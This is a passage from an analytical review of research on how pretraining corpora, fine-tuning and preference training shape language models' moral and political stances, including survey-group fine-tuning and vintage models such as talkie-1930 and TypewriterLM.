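The researchers started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and came from a collection that people in 75 countries had helped write. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed, and it agreed with the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100 replies. The researchers measured how much the probability of each stance changed, and how far through training that probability came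 close to its highest or lowest point.

One study used two popular datasets for supervised fine-tuning: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains artificial tasks meant to teach a model to follow instructions. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

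Bhatia and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances and that preference training usually changes them little. But their figures for a standard preference dataset include some sizable changes. The columns show three common methods of preference training:

| Change in the probability of a supportive reply | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
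| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The largest of these is bigger than the change in support for immigration that Alpaca produced. DPO's small figure for immigration is also misleading, because the probability of a neutral reply fell by 0.12 and that of an opposed reply rose by 0.10. Preference training seems to have had smaller effects than training on WildChat, but calling them minimal is an exaggeration.

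The researchers convincingly attribute the smaller effects to standard preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected replies take nearly the same stances. Under the post-training formula given earlier, two stances with equal scores keep their old odds, since exp(0) = 1. When Bhatia and colleagues made preference data in which the two replies took clearly different stances, training did reshape the model's stances, and the result depended on the method.

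This result supports part of the post-training explanation, because it shows that example replies can change a model's stances quickly. It doesn't show that the stances move toward those of WEIRD populations, because Bhatia and colleagues did not compare the models with people in different countries, and a neutral reply about immigration isn't obviously closer to Swedish opinion than to Indian. WildChat's replies came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. A model trained on them is partly copying an older model, so the result also shows how distillation could spread a moral outlook from one model to another.

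The result also suggests that a developer's stated aims are a poor guide to its model's values. A company that aims for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can get different stances on immigration depending on which example replies it uses. Stated principles can affect a model when developers train on them directly. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study in which Huang and colleagues trained a model to follow principles gathered from the public. The training reduced the model's bias on nine social dimensions and hardly changed its score on a test of general knowledge. But a reduction in social bias doesn't show that a model's moral judgments have moved closer to those of a particular population.

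### Fine-tuning toward particular groups

Developers could also try to correct the skew by training a model on the survey answers of the people it represents worst. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele reported trying this with Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese one. They divided people in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked the models to answer as a member of each group.

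They scored the models on one question, how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. The average answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. Each model answered 100 times for each group, and the researchers compared its answers with the group's:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |share of people answering *k* or lower − share of the model's answers at *k* or lower|

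The sum runs over *k* from 1 to 9. The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10.

The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American, and Qwen's five were all Chinese. The researchers trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to other World Values Survey questions. They left out every question about religion, so any improvement on the question about God would have to carry over from other subjects. Each model needed only about a thousand examples and less than 15 minutes of training.

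Bielik's average distance from its five target groups fell from 0.34 to 0.28, or by about 17%, and all five improved. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as a sign that the model had learned something general about how these Americans answer surveys. The effects on other groups make this doubtful:

| Groups outside the training data | Average change in Bielik's distance | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse |
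|---|---|---|---|
| Other Americans | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

If Bielik had learned about Americans in general, its answers for the other American groups should have improved more than its answers for Slovaks. The results fit a simpler explanation, that training made the model give higher numbers for everyone. This would make its answers more accurate for Slovaks, who rate God's importance almost as highly as Americans do, and less accurate for Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele also describe the change as a general upward shift. Before training, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American, and afterward they were all groups of older Chinese people.

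Training Qwen on Chinese answers made it worse at representing four of its five target groups. Its average distance from other Chinese groups also rose by 27.6%, while its distance from Americans fell by 13.5%. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small, or that its earlier post-training had made it less likely to call God unimportant, but they tested neither idea. They could test whether the content of the answers mattered by training the same models on another country's answers, or on the same answers in random order.

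They also say that a third model, Google's Gemma 3, answered about 7 for nearly every group, but they give its average distance from Chinese groups as 0.199. That distance can't be smaller than the difference between Gemma's average and the Chinese groups' average divided by 9, which is (7 − 2.8)/9, or about 0.47, so one of the two descriptions seems to be wrong.

The question about God isn't about right and wrong, so the study provides little evidence on whether a model can learn a society's moral norms this way. Research by Jinnai, described by Czolgowski and Iyasele, is more relevant. Jinnai compared a model trained on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms with one trained on Japanese text that reflected Western norms, and the model trained on English text did better. The moral content of the text therefore seems to matter more than its language. This is another reason not to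 expect much from general Arabic training, besides the trouble with placing AceGPT on the values map.

Another approach is to train a separate version of the model for each society, as Li and colleagues did with CultureLLM. They used questions from the World Values Survey and improved the models' results on tasks such as recognizing offensive language. With separate versions, training for one society doesn't make the model worse at representing another, but someone still has to decide which version a user gets.

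### Vintage models and their modern twins

Fine-tuning adds a small amount of text to a model that has already learned from the modern web. A vintage model learns only from text written before a fixed date, so it comes much closer to a controlled change in what a model learns from. The best-known example is talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

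They also released a second model with the same design and training budget, but trained on the modern web. Comparing the two models can separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training. Suppose that, before post-training, the vintage model approves of married women taking paid jobs 20% of the time and the modern model 80%. After identical post-training, the figures are 70% and 85%. The corpus would then have made a difference of 60 points, which post-training reduced to 15. If the two models had given the same answers before post-training, that would count against the corpus explanation.

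*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) makes the only moral comparison with talkie described here, but it used a different modern model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model differs from talkie in size, design and post-training as well as in training text. The study mainly tested whether talking to a model from the past would change people's belief that morality has declined. In it, 240 people each guessed one model's moral verdicts, and those who got talkie came to think less highly of the values of people a century ago.

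To prepare for this, they had both models complete 12 sentences about subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and women in high political office. A typical sentence began by describing a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support her. The model had to supply a one-word judgment and then a reason. The researchers drew 25 answers to each sentence and chose one to represent the model, favoring the side it took most often.

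Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie's representative answers defended spanking and the death penalty, and said that interracial marriages are unsuccessful because racial differences prevent harmony. These are answers to moral questions, so they are more informative than samples of old-fashioned prose. The rate of disagreement can't be generalized to morality as a whole, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, some of them by looking for questions on which American opinion had changed most. A list that included murder, theft and neglecting one's children would probably have produced more agreement.

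The way the researchers questioned GPT-5.5 may also have exaggerated its contrast with talkie. GPT-5.5 didn't take a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so they limited it to two options. A slight leaning one way then counts as full opposition to talkie. Talkie's answers about spanking and euthanasia were split, which a single representative answer can't show.

The researchers compared talkie's answers with old opinion polls. On the eight subjects taken from Gallup polls, its answer matched the majority's on five. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that talkie represents public opinion. The polls also came later than talkie's training text, since Gallup's began in 1935. Even a perfect model of that text might fail to match the polls, because publishing was mostly open to educated people with connections to institutions.

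Still, the result fits both the corpus explanation and the claim that any learner takes on the morality of its sample. It is also evidence against the strongest form of the questionnaire explanation, because a fixed habit of answering, such as always preferring the more tolerant option, could not have produced both models' answers. But the comparison can't rule out post-training as the cause of the difference, because the two models did not have the same post-training.

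Talkie also shows that a model trained mostly on Western text doesn't necessarily answer as Western people do today. It was trained only on English text, yet its answers oppose interracial marriage. If those answers do come from its training text, the skew in modern models must depend on recent Western writing in particular.

### Modern teachers and later text

A vintage model can pick up modern values when developers train it to hold a conversation. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that talkie's developers used feedback from AI systems for this training, and that another vintage model, GPT-1900, learned from replies written by modern models. This is a serious concern because Bhatia found that a fairly small amount of supervised fine-tuning can change a model's stances. Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie they used as instruction-tuned in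 one place and as not instruction-tuned in another, so it isn't clear how much modern training influenced its moral judgments.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training their own model, TypewriterLM, on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. For post-training, they required each example reply to use only words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus common function words such as "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary but not all modern judgment. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the first thousand instructions, and a modern model also helped select which replies to keep. The rule also restricts words, not opinions, so a reply could defend divorce using many of the words from a sermon against it.

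TypewriterLM does not yet provide evidence about moral learning, because Luo and colleagues did not compare its moral judgments with anyone's. They tested its general abilities, its knowledge of history and its grasp of words whose meanings changed during industrialization. They also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing models in such a family could show whether moral answers change gradually as the training text becomes more recent, as they should if models reflect that text.

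Later text can also get into the training data. Talkie could name the American president of 1936, and TypewriterLM produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the TypewriterLM leak to a journal or similar series that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's records gave the date of the first volume, so later volumes passed the filter.

To measure such leaks, they asked vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The figures below come from the more lenient of their two scoring methods, which didn't require the correct year.

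| Model | Latest intended text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set of instructions | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column understates the leaks, because the models also failed to recall many events they could legitimately have learned about. If TypewriterLM's text had covered later history as well as it covered earlier history, the model would presumably have recalled about 20% of the later events. It recalled 0.6%, which is about 3% of that. The corresponding figure for talkie is 1.7%.

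These adjusted figures cover only events. An introduction added later to a Victorian novel could pass on modern ideas about marriage without mentioning anything that happened after 1913. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked social values are hard to detect, since researchers would have to prompt the model for relevant answers and judge them one by one.

Leaks and modern post-training would both tend to make a vintage model's morality look more modern. They are unlikely to explain why talkie defends spanking or objects to interracial marriage, and without them talkie might differ from GPT-5.5 even more. They are a bigger problem when a vintage model gives an answer that people would give today. If talkie approved of contraception, for example, it might have learned this from writers of the 1920s, from a later document, or from the modern system that taught it to converse.
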